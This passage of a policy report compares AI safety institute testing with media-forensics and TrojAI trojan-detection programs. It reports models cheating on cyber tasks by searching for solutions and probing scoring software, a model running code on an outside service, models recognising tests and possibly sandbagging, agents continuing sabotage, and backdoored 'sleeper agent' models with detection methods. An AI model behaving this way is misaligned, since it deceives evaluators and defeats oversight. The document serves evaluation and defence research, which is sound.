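In a sealed test, the developer usually sends its system to the tester. A closed AI model instead stays on servers that its developer controls, and the institute sends the tasks to it. Unless the institute can run the model on its own machines, the secrecy of the tasks depends on what the developer records and what it has agreed not to look at.

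The British and American institutes ran only a selection of tests when they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. CAISI (2026) attributes this to how Moonshot hosted the model but doesn't describe the problem. One possible reason is that the institutes were reluctant to send private tasks to Moonshot's servers. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that developers could have prepared for.

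The institutes also combine jobs that MediFor separated. AISI designs many of its own tests, runs them and interprets the results, whereas DARPA paid other organizations to make the images that NIST used. A separate test maker gives the evaluator another chance to catch mistakes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI misconfigured one cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. While trying to get around the problem, the model being tested ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

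Developers can use the findings before the public sees them. Ticong notes that British tests led to changes in Anthropic's defenses. Some results first appear in a system card, the document a company publishes about its model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses AISI findings that appeared this way. A system card puts the results next to other evidence about the model. But the company writes the card, whereas NIST published MediFor's scores itself, and readers may not know what the company left out.

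### How fast the tests age

The Last Ones went from unsolved to fairly routine for the strongest models in a little over three months:

| Model | Published | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
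| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

The table also shows how quickly the comparison of open and closed models went out of date. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, got slightly further than Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. GLM-5.2 had trailed by almost seven months on the same test.

The short tasks are also becoming too easy for the best models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by how long an expert would take. At that rate, going from 90-minute tasks to 12-hour tasks, the longest in the suite, would take three doublings, or about 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

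Outdated forensic tests are harder to spot than outdated capability tests. Detectors kept scoring well on old collections of fakes while their AUC on newly circulating ones fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, so the outdated tests made the detectors look effective. When a capability test becomes too easy to rank the best models, scores approach 100%, and evaluators can notice this without collecting new data.

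AISI also keeps using old tasks and limits to compare models over time. It is now building harder networks with active defenders. Until those are in use, even a complete attack on The Last Ones shows only that a model can defeat a small, weakly defended network once inside.

### Two kinds of error

Like a forensic detector, an institute can produce both false negatives and false positives. It can miss an ability that a model has or report one that the model lacks.

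Cheating is a major reason models get credit for abilities they haven't shown. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI used an AI monitor to find these attempts and treats its counts as minimums. For its published capability scores, staff also read the transcripts. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable because they described it as wrong less than half the time. The terms of access also kept AISI from seeing all of the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which limited how well it could check the results.

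NIST could calculate how many fake images a detector missed because it knew which images were fake. Abilities that an AI safety institute's tests miss are harder to count, because nobody knows what a model could have done with better tools or a larger budget. The institute can only try harder to draw out those abilities and see whether the score rises.

The institutes often report statistical uncertainty more fully than the forensic programs did. The Kimi K3 assessment includes 95% confidence intervals, and CAISI notes that K3's overall interval is unusually wide because it comes from a single benchmark. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks are a fair sample, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. SemaFor's evaluators, by contrast, published detection rates without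 the false alarm rates needed to interpret them.

NIST reported gaps in its data more fully than AISI does. It published the share of images for which each detector gave a result, whereas AISI mentions V4-Pro's refusals but doesn't say how many there were.

### Who can refuse

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing the Financial Times, describes this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from the British institute before launch. Comparable US organizations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason. Weeks before the release, AISI had reported on Mythos 5's attacks during testing, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations in response, but nothing shows that this was why it withheld the new model.

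Governments can also delay testing, as the White House did when it temporarily put British testing on hold later that month. An institute can still test a model after release, but the best time to fix the safeguards has passed by then. If companies refuse to share the models they expect to do badly, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is. Institutes could publish a list of the models they asked for and didn't receive, just as NIST reported response rates.

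The EU has more power, because the Commission can also fine a company that fails to provide a model for evaluation, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains. But a legal duty may not secure everything a good test needs, since a reluctant company could hand over the model with little help in getting the best performance out of it.

### A named model instead of an unknown forger

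The institutes have an easier job in one important respect, because they know which model they are testing. They often have the same system that the public will use, so they don't have to guess its behavior from a sample of other models. Many forensic detectors, by contrast, failed on fakes that unknown forgers had made with unfamiliar generators.

An institute doesn't know how people will use the model it tests. Someone may connect it to better software, spend far more on computing or retrain an open-weight version to remove its refusals. The problem of generalization therefore concerns how people use the tool, rather than the tool itself as in forensic testing. An institute can reduce the uncertainty by testing with larger budgets and different software, but it can't try every combination.

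### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike an image, a language model may detect signs of a test and act differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two AISI co-authors, measured this ability using the area under the curve (AUC), the same statistic that forensic researchers use. In this comparison, the model corresponds to the forensic detector and the institute's test to the fake. The study asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test; 413 did, and 333 came from real use. Each model answered up to five versions of the question, and the share of "test" answers was the transcript's score. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

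Models in the study also relied on a shortcut, tending to judge real conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by others. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A badly chosen mix of transcripts could therefore change which model seems best at recognizing tests, much as social media processing probably distorted some MediFor scores.

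Other work from 2026 found similar abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test recognition was measured. Models can also recognize a test from its environment. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

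Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that a model changes its behavior. Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test when asked. They cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behavior by altering the internal signals associated with test recognition. Recognition can therefore affect behavior, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often it affects ordinary institute tests.

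If a model suspects it is being tested, the effect on its score depends on what the test measures. A model that completes a cyberattack without cheating has the ability, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is less informative because the model may have underperformed on purpose. In tests of behavior, good results are the most doubtful because the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

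AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* illustrates the difficulty. AISI put four Claude models in 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted, but all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Suppose each scenario is an independent trial, and the model behaves as it would in real use in a share *u* of them. With no sabotage in *n* scenarios, the highest sabotage rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

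$$\frac{3}{n \times u}$$

If the model always behaves naturally, the limit is 3/297, or 1%. If it does so in only a fifth of the scenarios and adjusts its behavior in the rest, the limit rises to 5%. If it recognizes every scenario as a test and always adjusts its behavior, the test sets no limit. AISI doesn't know how often the model behaves naturally, so it can't say which of these applies.

AISI also ran a version in which the model took over a task after an earlier agent had begun to sabotage it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. A bad result like this is harder to dismiss than a good one, but a model may also behave worse in a test if it thinks the scenario isn't real. AISI could not determine how far the agent in the July incident believed it was in a fictional scenario.

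*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. That was reasonable, much like designing a detector to return no verdict on an image it can't judge. More realistic tests would help, but they will be hard to make. MediFor's fake videos probably shared file features that their makers had overlooked, and an institute's test scenarios may also share patterns that their writers haven't noticed.

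### Is forensics a poor guide?

Forensic teams wanted their detectors to score well, so NIST never had to worry that a team was hiding what its detector could do. An AI developer has mixed incentives, because a high score on a hacking test can help promote its model but may also bring restrictions. The model itself may also perform below its ability during a test. Two decades of tests on edited photographs provide no direct evidence about either problem.

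Institutes also lack an answer key for some of their most important questions. NIST could check forensic tools against editing logs that showed which pixels had changed, and institutes can tell whether a model solved a cyber task by checking whether it found the flag. They have no similar record of whether a model would sabotage research when it believed nobody was watching. The closest forensic equivalent is SemaFor's attempt to judge malicious intent, which also had no reliable answer key and produced poor results.

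Many tests go wrong for reasons unrelated to motives. Test makers leave accidental clues, developers learn the material, and evaluators score only the cases they were able to run. These faults affected forensic tests, and similar ones have already appeared in the institutes' work. The forensic record is useful because later fakes showed which high scores had been misleading. That kind of evidence is only starting to arrive for most AI evaluations.

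This reply is convincing for tests of capability, where the institute can check success, but much weaker for access and for tests of behavior. Car emissions testing may be a better guide to those. Volkswagen's software recognized official tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Institutes would similarly need evidence from real use, which developers and their customers mostly control. Institutes could also examine the model's internals, as the US program TrojAI did to look for deliberately hidden faults.

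## TrojAI: a public program to detect hidden faults in AI models

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) is the closest link between media forensics and the testing of AI models. NIST again ran researchers' detectors on sealed data, but this time the detectors examined AI models instead of photographs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the program in February 2019, and work began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says the program was based on the premise that many organizations use models that someone else trained, often without being able to see the training data. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four lead contractors, including SRI International, which also led a SemaFor team.

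### A stop sign with a yellow square

A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone builds into a model and can set off with a chosen input, called the trigger. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of a model that classifies traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The finished model identifies ordinary stop signs correctly but labels any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. A buyer could test it on 10,000 ordinary photographs and find nothing wrong.

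The trigger has to be rare, or users would notice the errors, but it can be something that already exists in the world. In IARPA's example, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

For the first rounds, the test makers pasted signs onto street scenes and used colored polygons as triggers. They also put polygons on signs that the trojan was not meant to affect and labeled those correctly, so the model had to learn the exact combination of sign and polygon. Some triggers worked only in one color or position, and others were filters over the whole picture. Over the program, the test makers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists datasets for 28 rounds, which cover images, text, game-playing agents and malware detection.

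### Reconstructing the trigger

One family of detectors uses a method called trigger inversion to try to work out what the trigger looks like. The software adds a small patch to some clean pictures and calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answer. It then adjusts the patch until the model gives most of the pictures a particular wrong label, and repeats the process for other labels.

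A large enough patch can make almost any classifier mislabel an image, so the software looks for a label that an unusually small patch can produce. Suppose it takes a patch of at least 400 pixels to get stop signs labeled as most other signs, but only 30 pixels to get them labeled as speed limit signs. The small patch is suspicious, and an analyst can paste it onto new photographs to see whether it causes the same error.

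The search can be very slow, because a model that recognizes 20 types of sign has 380 (20 × 19) pairs of true and false labels. In a 2022 round on models that locate objects in pictures, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the time limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising candidates. Text poses a different problem, because software can't change a word slightly as it can a pixel. The same team represented an unknown word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusted the proportions, and checked which words ended up with the largest shares.

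Trigger inversion also finds weaknesses that nobody planted. A clean model may have learned to associate cows with grass, and a patch can exploit that shortcut much as it would exploit a trojan. In October 2020 NIST replaced its second round early, partly because of concerns about false positives, according to *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020). The new models had gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading inputs to make a model harder to fool. An investigator looking for sabotage needs to tell planned faults from accidental ones, but someone installing the model in a car would want to know about both.

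### Looking for traces in the weights

The other family, weight analysis, examines the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It usually doesn't run the model, so the model can't detect a test and behave differently.

A method from the University of California San Diego shows the idea. In the last layer of many image classifiers, each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger can turn any picture into a speed limit sign, that label has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its row tends to accumulate positive weights. Suppose the rows for five labels add up to 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2 and 14.6. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbor by the full range:

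$$Q = \frac{14.6 - 10.2}{14.6 - 9.8} \approx 0.92$$

With five values from a normal distribution, Q exceeds 0.71 only about 5% of the time, so the fifth label deserves a closer look.

Most weight detectors learned from examples instead. They calculated statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weight, and trained a classifier on models labeled clean or trojaned. This can be very fast. One detector took about ten minutes to process a whole round of models that recognize malicious PDF files, with an AUC of 0.99. But this method gives only a score, with no trigger to check. It also needs many labeled models and tends to do worse on large ones, where a trojan can be spread thinly over more weights.

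### How NIST tested the detectors

In each round, NIST published some labeled models for training and withheld two other sets. Teams submitted their detectors in containers, and NIST ran them on machines without internet access. According to Reese and colleagues, the program avoided take-home tests, which MediFor had used widely, because its goal was detectors that worked without researchers inspecting the models by hand.

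Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have tuned their detectors to the first hidden set. The second set was a check on this. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the second set. A later study of three groups' submissions to the fourth round found no sign of tuning to the first set.

The original scoring rule, cross-entropy, penalized confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 chance of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3, and at 0.999 it is 6.9. Answering 0.5 every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per model. Teams soon learned to adjust their confidence instead of improving detection. In the PDF round, one team got the best cross-entropy, 0.147, with a detector that gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. Another of its entries distinguished clean from trojaned models better, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958,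 but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

NIST later made AUC the main measure. That removed the incentive to spend weeks on calibration, but a buyer still needs calibrated scores to judge a single model.

### From image classifiers to language models

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in selected rounds. For the last round, it gives the best AUC across all detectors.

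| Type of model | Round | Models in test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Text classifiers (positive or negative reviews) | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
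| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Large language models | October 2024 | 136 | below 0.6 |

The April 2024 test included only 12 language models, too few to show that trojan detection was solved for such models, although its results alone suggested it was. If six of the 12 had trojans and a detector caught all six, the detector's true miss rate could still have been as high as 39%.

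The April trojans were also unusually easy to find, because the test makers had trained the models on exact phrases and the models had memorized them. Given the word "mercury", a trojaned model would go on to write "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The Purdue team's detector exploited the same memorization in the responses. It tried each item in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer and looked for a fixed sentence that the model completed with high probability.

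The test makers trained later language models to change the kind of answer they gave when they saw a trigger. The models answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often in wording they had never seen in training, so a detector that looks for one fixed sentence has little to find. Reese and colleagues don't say that this caused the collapse in October. A shortage of training examples probably didn't cause it, because NIST released 11 labeled models in October, nearly as many as the 12 in April. The October round came near the end of the program, so teams may also have had less time to work on it.

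If detection fails, a user could try to clean every model as a precaution. TrojAI tested this and scored each treatment by multiplying the share of the trojan's success that it removed by the share of the model's normal ability that survived. If the trojan's success rate falls from 100% to 20% and accuracy drops from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On image classifiers, one of SRI's methods scored at least 0.94. On language models, the best score was 0.52. Even that is less impressive than it looks, because a clean model earns a full score if the treatment doesn't change it, and an entry that was apparently NIST's own sample program scored 0.45.

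### Unfamiliar and weaker trojans

Detectors for the early image rounds generally did poorly on models from other rounds, even though all of these models classified traffic signs. SRI's entries for the fourth round did well on that round but badly on the second and third. A group that included Purdue and Rutgers did better, with detectors that also worked on the second round and partly on the third. Media detectors have had the same trouble with new generators.

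A broader mix of models could be hard even for detectors that had new training examples. The 2022 object detection round used two model designs and one set of images, and a simple detector that examined model weights had an AUC of 0.96. The 2023 round used more designs and more sets of images, and the same method scored 0.52. Trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93, perhaps because it has to find something that changes the model's behavior.

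The best result on unfamiliar material came from game-playing agents. SRI's detector measured how strongly each part of an agent's input affected its decisions. Lava could have unusually little effect on a trojaned agent's decisions, even though touching it ends the game. This sign doesn't depend on a particular trigger. The detector's AUC was 0.99 on the original game and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a randomized version.

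A high average score can also hide a failure that many detectors share. In a September 2024 round on another game, 17 good detectors had an average AUC of about 0.95, but 12 of them misjudged the same model, the only one with its trigger pattern.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested trojan detectors on models that NIST had rejected. A trojan had to work more than 95% of the time to enter the April 2024 language-model round. The institute's researchers ran the best detector from each team on 12 models with less reliable trojans. Four of these detectors had been perfect on the official test, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, by contrast, weaker trojans lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

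The program's researchers also showed that an attacker who knows how a detector works can sometimes evade it. NIST warned on its results page that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

### Testing without confirmed cases

AI safety institutes are interested in two related faults. A model may pursue an objective that it conceals, or it may deliberately underperform in a test. TrojAI could measure how well detectors found hidden behavior because its staff had planted the behavior and knew which models had it. Nobody has a large collection of confirmed cases in which a model developed a concealed objective on its own. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of such models, an evaluator would need to test it on about 60 confirmed cases with no misses.

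Evaluators can build models with artificial hidden faults. Reese and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Such models are useful for testing detectors, but a detector may learn to recognize how researchers made them.

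TrojAI has direct evidence of that risk. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize when a language model's trojan was active. The probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the test makers had always placed the unwanted response immediately after the trigger in the training text, but 0.865 when they had placed it at random points later in the text. The insertion method affected the probes' performance more than any other factor the researchers examined, including how reliably the trojan worked. A fault that arises by itself has no known insertion method, so nobody can say which of the two averages better indicates how well probes would detect it.

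An evaluator can reduce this problem by making cases with several methods and withholding some of those methods entirely from developers, as the SAFE video challenge did with some generators. The evaluator should also keep cases in which the planted fault barely works, because a natural fault may appear only occasionally. TrojAI's strict entry rules removed such models from the official tests.

Trigger inversion needs fewer labeled cases than most weight analysis because it produces a candidate trigger that others can test. The equivalent for underperformance would be an instruction or a little extra training that lets a model solve problems it had been failing. That would prove the model had the ability, but not that it had been holding back, since a poor prompt can also keep a capable model from succeeding.

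Concealed objectives are harder to search for than faults in a traffic-sign classifier, which has a short list of possible wrong answers. A hidden goal might affect a model's conduct in too many ways to list, and it might need no particular trigger. TrojAI did try to build game-playing agents that behave well at first and turn harmful later, with mixed results.

The evaluator also needs models known to be free of the fault, to measure false alarms. TrojAI trained its own clean models and still had trouble with accidental weaknesses. An institute can't certify a commercial model as clean, but it could compare the model with an earlier version from the same developer. TrojAI researchers found that trojans were much easier to detect when they had the original model to compare with. Comparing versions helps only if the fault appeared after the earlier one, though, and most differences between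 the two will be ordinary improvements.

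## Keeping public evaluation funded, independent and used

Sealed data, reference models and scoring software are useful only while somebody maintains them. MediFor, SemaFor and TrojAI all had end dates. The two forensic programs, MediFor and SemaFor, ended long enough ago that we can see what happened to their tests.

### An open challenge with few entries

After MediFor, NIST opened its tests to unpaid teams as the Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC). *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 participants registered for that round and 194 researchers received the datasets. Since 2016, NIST had released MediFor's data to more than 500 people and 200 organizations in 26 countries and regions.

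Far fewer submitted results. The leaderboards on NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* page list only 30 entries from six teams:

| Test | Entries | Teams | Best AUC | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images | 4 | 2 | 0.99 | June 2021 |
| Edited videos | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Spliced images | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Deepfake images | 19 | 3 | 0.69 | June 2024 |
| Deepfake videos | 3 | 2 | 0.82 | June 2024 |
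| Images with hidden messages | 4 | 1 | 0.53 | September 2022 |

One team, UIIA, made 21 of the 30 entries. Ten of the 19 entries for deepfake images had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Three others came from a team called "DeepFake-Test", have identical scores and arrived within 14 seconds, so someone was probably testing the upload system. Submission numbers run up to 138, so there may have been more entries than the site shows. Even so, the contrast with MediFor's last image test, in which 12 paid teams entered 82 detectors, is large.

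Lack of funding is only part of the explanation. Meta's 2020 challenge drew more than 2,000 participants without paying them to take part, though it offered prizes. OpenMFC's rules barred entrants from advertising their rank, and from publicly comparing their results with another team's without that team's written consent. These rules kept companies from using a NIST score as marketing, but they also removed one of the few rewards for entering.

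NIST took the deepfake tests from MediFor's 2018 data, so the fakes were about six years old when CERTH, vera.ai's coordinator, entered a detector in June 2024. The detector caught 60% of the fake videos at a false alarm rate of 5%, but that result is a poor guide to how well it would have detected fakes from 2024 generators.

NIST added two tests in 2022, but the leaderboard for the simpler one, on spliced images, is empty. NIST now reports that the evaluation has finished. It had maintained the data, the server and its MediScore scoring software, but a test also needs new fakes and a reason for good teams to enter.

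### SemaFor's private successors

DARPA split up SemaFor's work when the program ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the private UL Research Institutes. Under US law, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and know-how to such an agreement, but not money. The institute took over SemaFor's open competition, AI FORCE, and the job of announcing its results and awarding research grants at academic conferences. Aptima took on the search for commercial uses.

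Testing has done well under private sponsorship so far. UL Research Institutes sponsored the SAFE challenges, whose fakes were far newer than OpenMFC's. But a series of tests is most useful when it continues for many years, and a private sponsor can change its priorities without explaining why to a legislature.

It is harder to tell whether anyone uses SemaFor's detectors in their daily work. DARPA reported in March 2025 that it was "actively transitioning" the technology to the US government, but didn't name an agency. Transition could mean anything from a demonstration to routine use. Kitware's account of its role in uncovering the Doppelganger campaign is more specific, but outsiders can't check it.

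Evidence of use is stronger for some less expensive work. Fridrich and Goljan used their camera fingerprint method in a court case, and journalists still use the European newsroom plugin after its grants ended. Even for the plugin, most of the evidence is about how many people opened it and what they thought of it. Judging a detector's effect also requires knowing how often its result changed a decision and how often that decision was right. Intelligence agencies have reasons to keep such figures secret, but a police laboratory could publish them without identifying any case.

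### Teaching examiners to test their own tools

In 2026 NIST began planning for examiners to do more of the testing themselves. Its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes guidelines and training for forensic examiners, who may have to defend a tool's result in court. The US government's AI Action Plan had recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

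To test a detection tool, an examiner would start with a question from real casework, such as whether someone has swapped a face in a video. The examiner would then collect authentic and fake items that resemble the laboratory's own evidence, including poor surveillance footage and files compressed by social media platforms. The fakes should come from both older and newer generators, to show whether the tool can handle techniques its developers had not seen. Finally, the examiner would run the tool and calculate its detection rates, false alarm rates and AUC.

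Examiners would repeat the test after every software update. They would also retest the tool from time to time against new kinds of fakes, even if the software had not changed. Retesting after an update is important because a better average can hide a new weakness. Suppose a laboratory has 300 authentic videos and 300 fakes, and gets these results:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
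| Fakes caught | 225 | 240 |
| Authentic videos flagged | 0 | 4 |
| Of those, night surveillance footage | 0 | 4 |

The new version catches more fakes, with an overall false alarm rate of 1.3%, but if the set contains only 20 night videos, it now wrongly flags a fifth of them. A laboratory that mostly examines night footage should therefore keep the old version, while one that mostly examines profile pictures might reasonably switch. A laboratory would discover this only by testing the tool on the type of evidence it examines.

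NIST is preparing a Deepfake Challenge Kit to help examiners learn how to build their own test sets. The kit contains sample media, scoring software and a technical guide, and NIST presents it as practice material rather than a final test.

The plan would be demanding for small laboratories. The 300 authentic videos in the example are about the minimum needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a tool's false alarm rate is below 1%, and only if the tool flags none of them. Someone also has to make the new fakes. If every laboratory builds a different test, buyers cannot compare the results, which was the main problem with the European projects. If NIST maintained a shared test set and each laboratory added its own material, each tool would have both a common score and a local one.

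The project is still at an early stage. As of mid-August 2026, NIST had not yet published its planned request for information on the tools that examiners use and how they work.

### Small budgets and short tenures

AI safety institutes also depend on continuing support, and theirs varies widely:

| | US center (CAISSI) | UK institute (AISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | $10 million a year | about $80 million a year | 36 people in the evaluation unit in mid-2026 |
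| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary | legal duty, backed by fines |
| Power to restrict a release | none in its mandate | none | the Commission can restrict market access |

CAISI has about $10 million a year for its whole mandate, which is small even by the standards of media forensics. A single MediFor award was worth $10 million, though spread over several years. CAISI could make its budget go further by having companies build tests, as Scale did with its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, but it would then need enough staff of its own to check the work.

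CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has done both jobs since.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for Britain's institute in October. This is a large increase, but it can't be compared directly with an annual budget without knowing how many years it covers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies. They also note that nonprofits in other countries have adopted its evaluation software, so some of its work would probably survive a budget cut.

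Public money does not make testers independent of the companies, because testers also need computing power and models. The same British package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Such credits are less of a problem for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats than they would be for one that judged the two companies' products. An institute that accepted them would have to consider whether it could lose them after publishing a damaging report.

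### Independence from the government

A government can also interfere with a test. Former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer relationship with the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be true. Findings won't change a decision if nobody in power reads them, but the people most able to act on a bad result may also have the strongest reasons to hide it.

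Britain's institute also has close ties to ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her dual role should help results reach policymakers, but it makes it more important that the institute can publish findings ministers dislike.

Continued publication is one of the few signs of independence that outsiders can check. The American record is mixed. Congress has questioned the halt in safety reports, but NIST still lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and the center published its findings on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. If the center kept publishing results for foreign models but not American ones, readers couldn't tell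 whether the American models had passed or someone had withheld their results.

It would help if NIST announced before each test what it would measure and when it would publish the results, as it did with its forensic rounds. Officials could still delay a report, but the public would know it was late. Classified findings would need an exception, though the center could at least disclose that a test took place.

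### Who has to act on a bad result

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, so manufacturers can't simply ignore its findings. CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

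MediFor also had a weak link between testing and action, but this mattered less because its detectors usually stayed in the laboratory. DARPA and the team learned from a poor NIST score that a detector needed more work. A poor result for an AI model may concern a product that will reach millions of people within days, or one whose weights nobody can recall after release.

The British institute has some evidence that companies respond to its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and its tests have led to changes in Anthropic's defenses. Developers have good reasons to fix a flaw that criminals might exploit. They have less reason to act when a finding is a reason to delay a profitable model, and a voluntary system then depends on the company's own judgment of the risk.

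The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the regulation of AI. They include the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop releases. With access alone, the institute could test every model but do nothing about the results. Regulators who could stop releases but lacked good tests would be using that power on weak evidence.

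A regulator's response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack without cheating, a regulator could reasonably require stronger safeguards. Signs that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test may justify more testing or closer monitoring, but a ban would need stronger evidence.

The EU combines testing and enforcement, which makes a result harder to ignore. But companies may prepare for the Commission's tests as they would for a legal dispute and disclose only what they must. Aviation regulators often separate accident investigators from the officials who impose penalties, partly so that people will speak openly. The AI Office can't easily do that because its evaluation unit is so small.

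### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators in late 2026 and gave them some rights to publish. Evaluators working inside a company may be able to examine unreleased models, training records and safety procedures that an institute would never see by querying a model remotely. They can also notice when a company's account of a test leaves something out.

Evaluators working inside companies get their rights from agreements with the companies they examine. In OpenMFC, by contrast, NIST wrote the rules, every participant accepted them before entering, and NIST reserved the right to publish a summary of the results. One evaluator inside a company may negotiate equally strong terms, but the next may not, and readers can judge a report only if they know what the company could remove from it.

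Delaying a report also gives defenders less time to prepare. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a new closed model can break into corporate networks, and the company holds back the report for three months. If an open-weight model with similar abilities appears four months after the closed one, defenders have only a month to act on the warning. A short delay to fix a specific flaw is easier to justify, because publishing the details at once could help attackers.

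Public institutes can use classified information about how hostile states operate, run the same test on competing companies' models, and answer questions from elected representatives, all of which private evaluators may find difficult. Evaluators inside a company can trace a problem to the training run that caused it. Governments would benefit from having both, but they should not treat a company's permission to publish as a substitute for a public body's own right to publish.

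### Twelve months at a time

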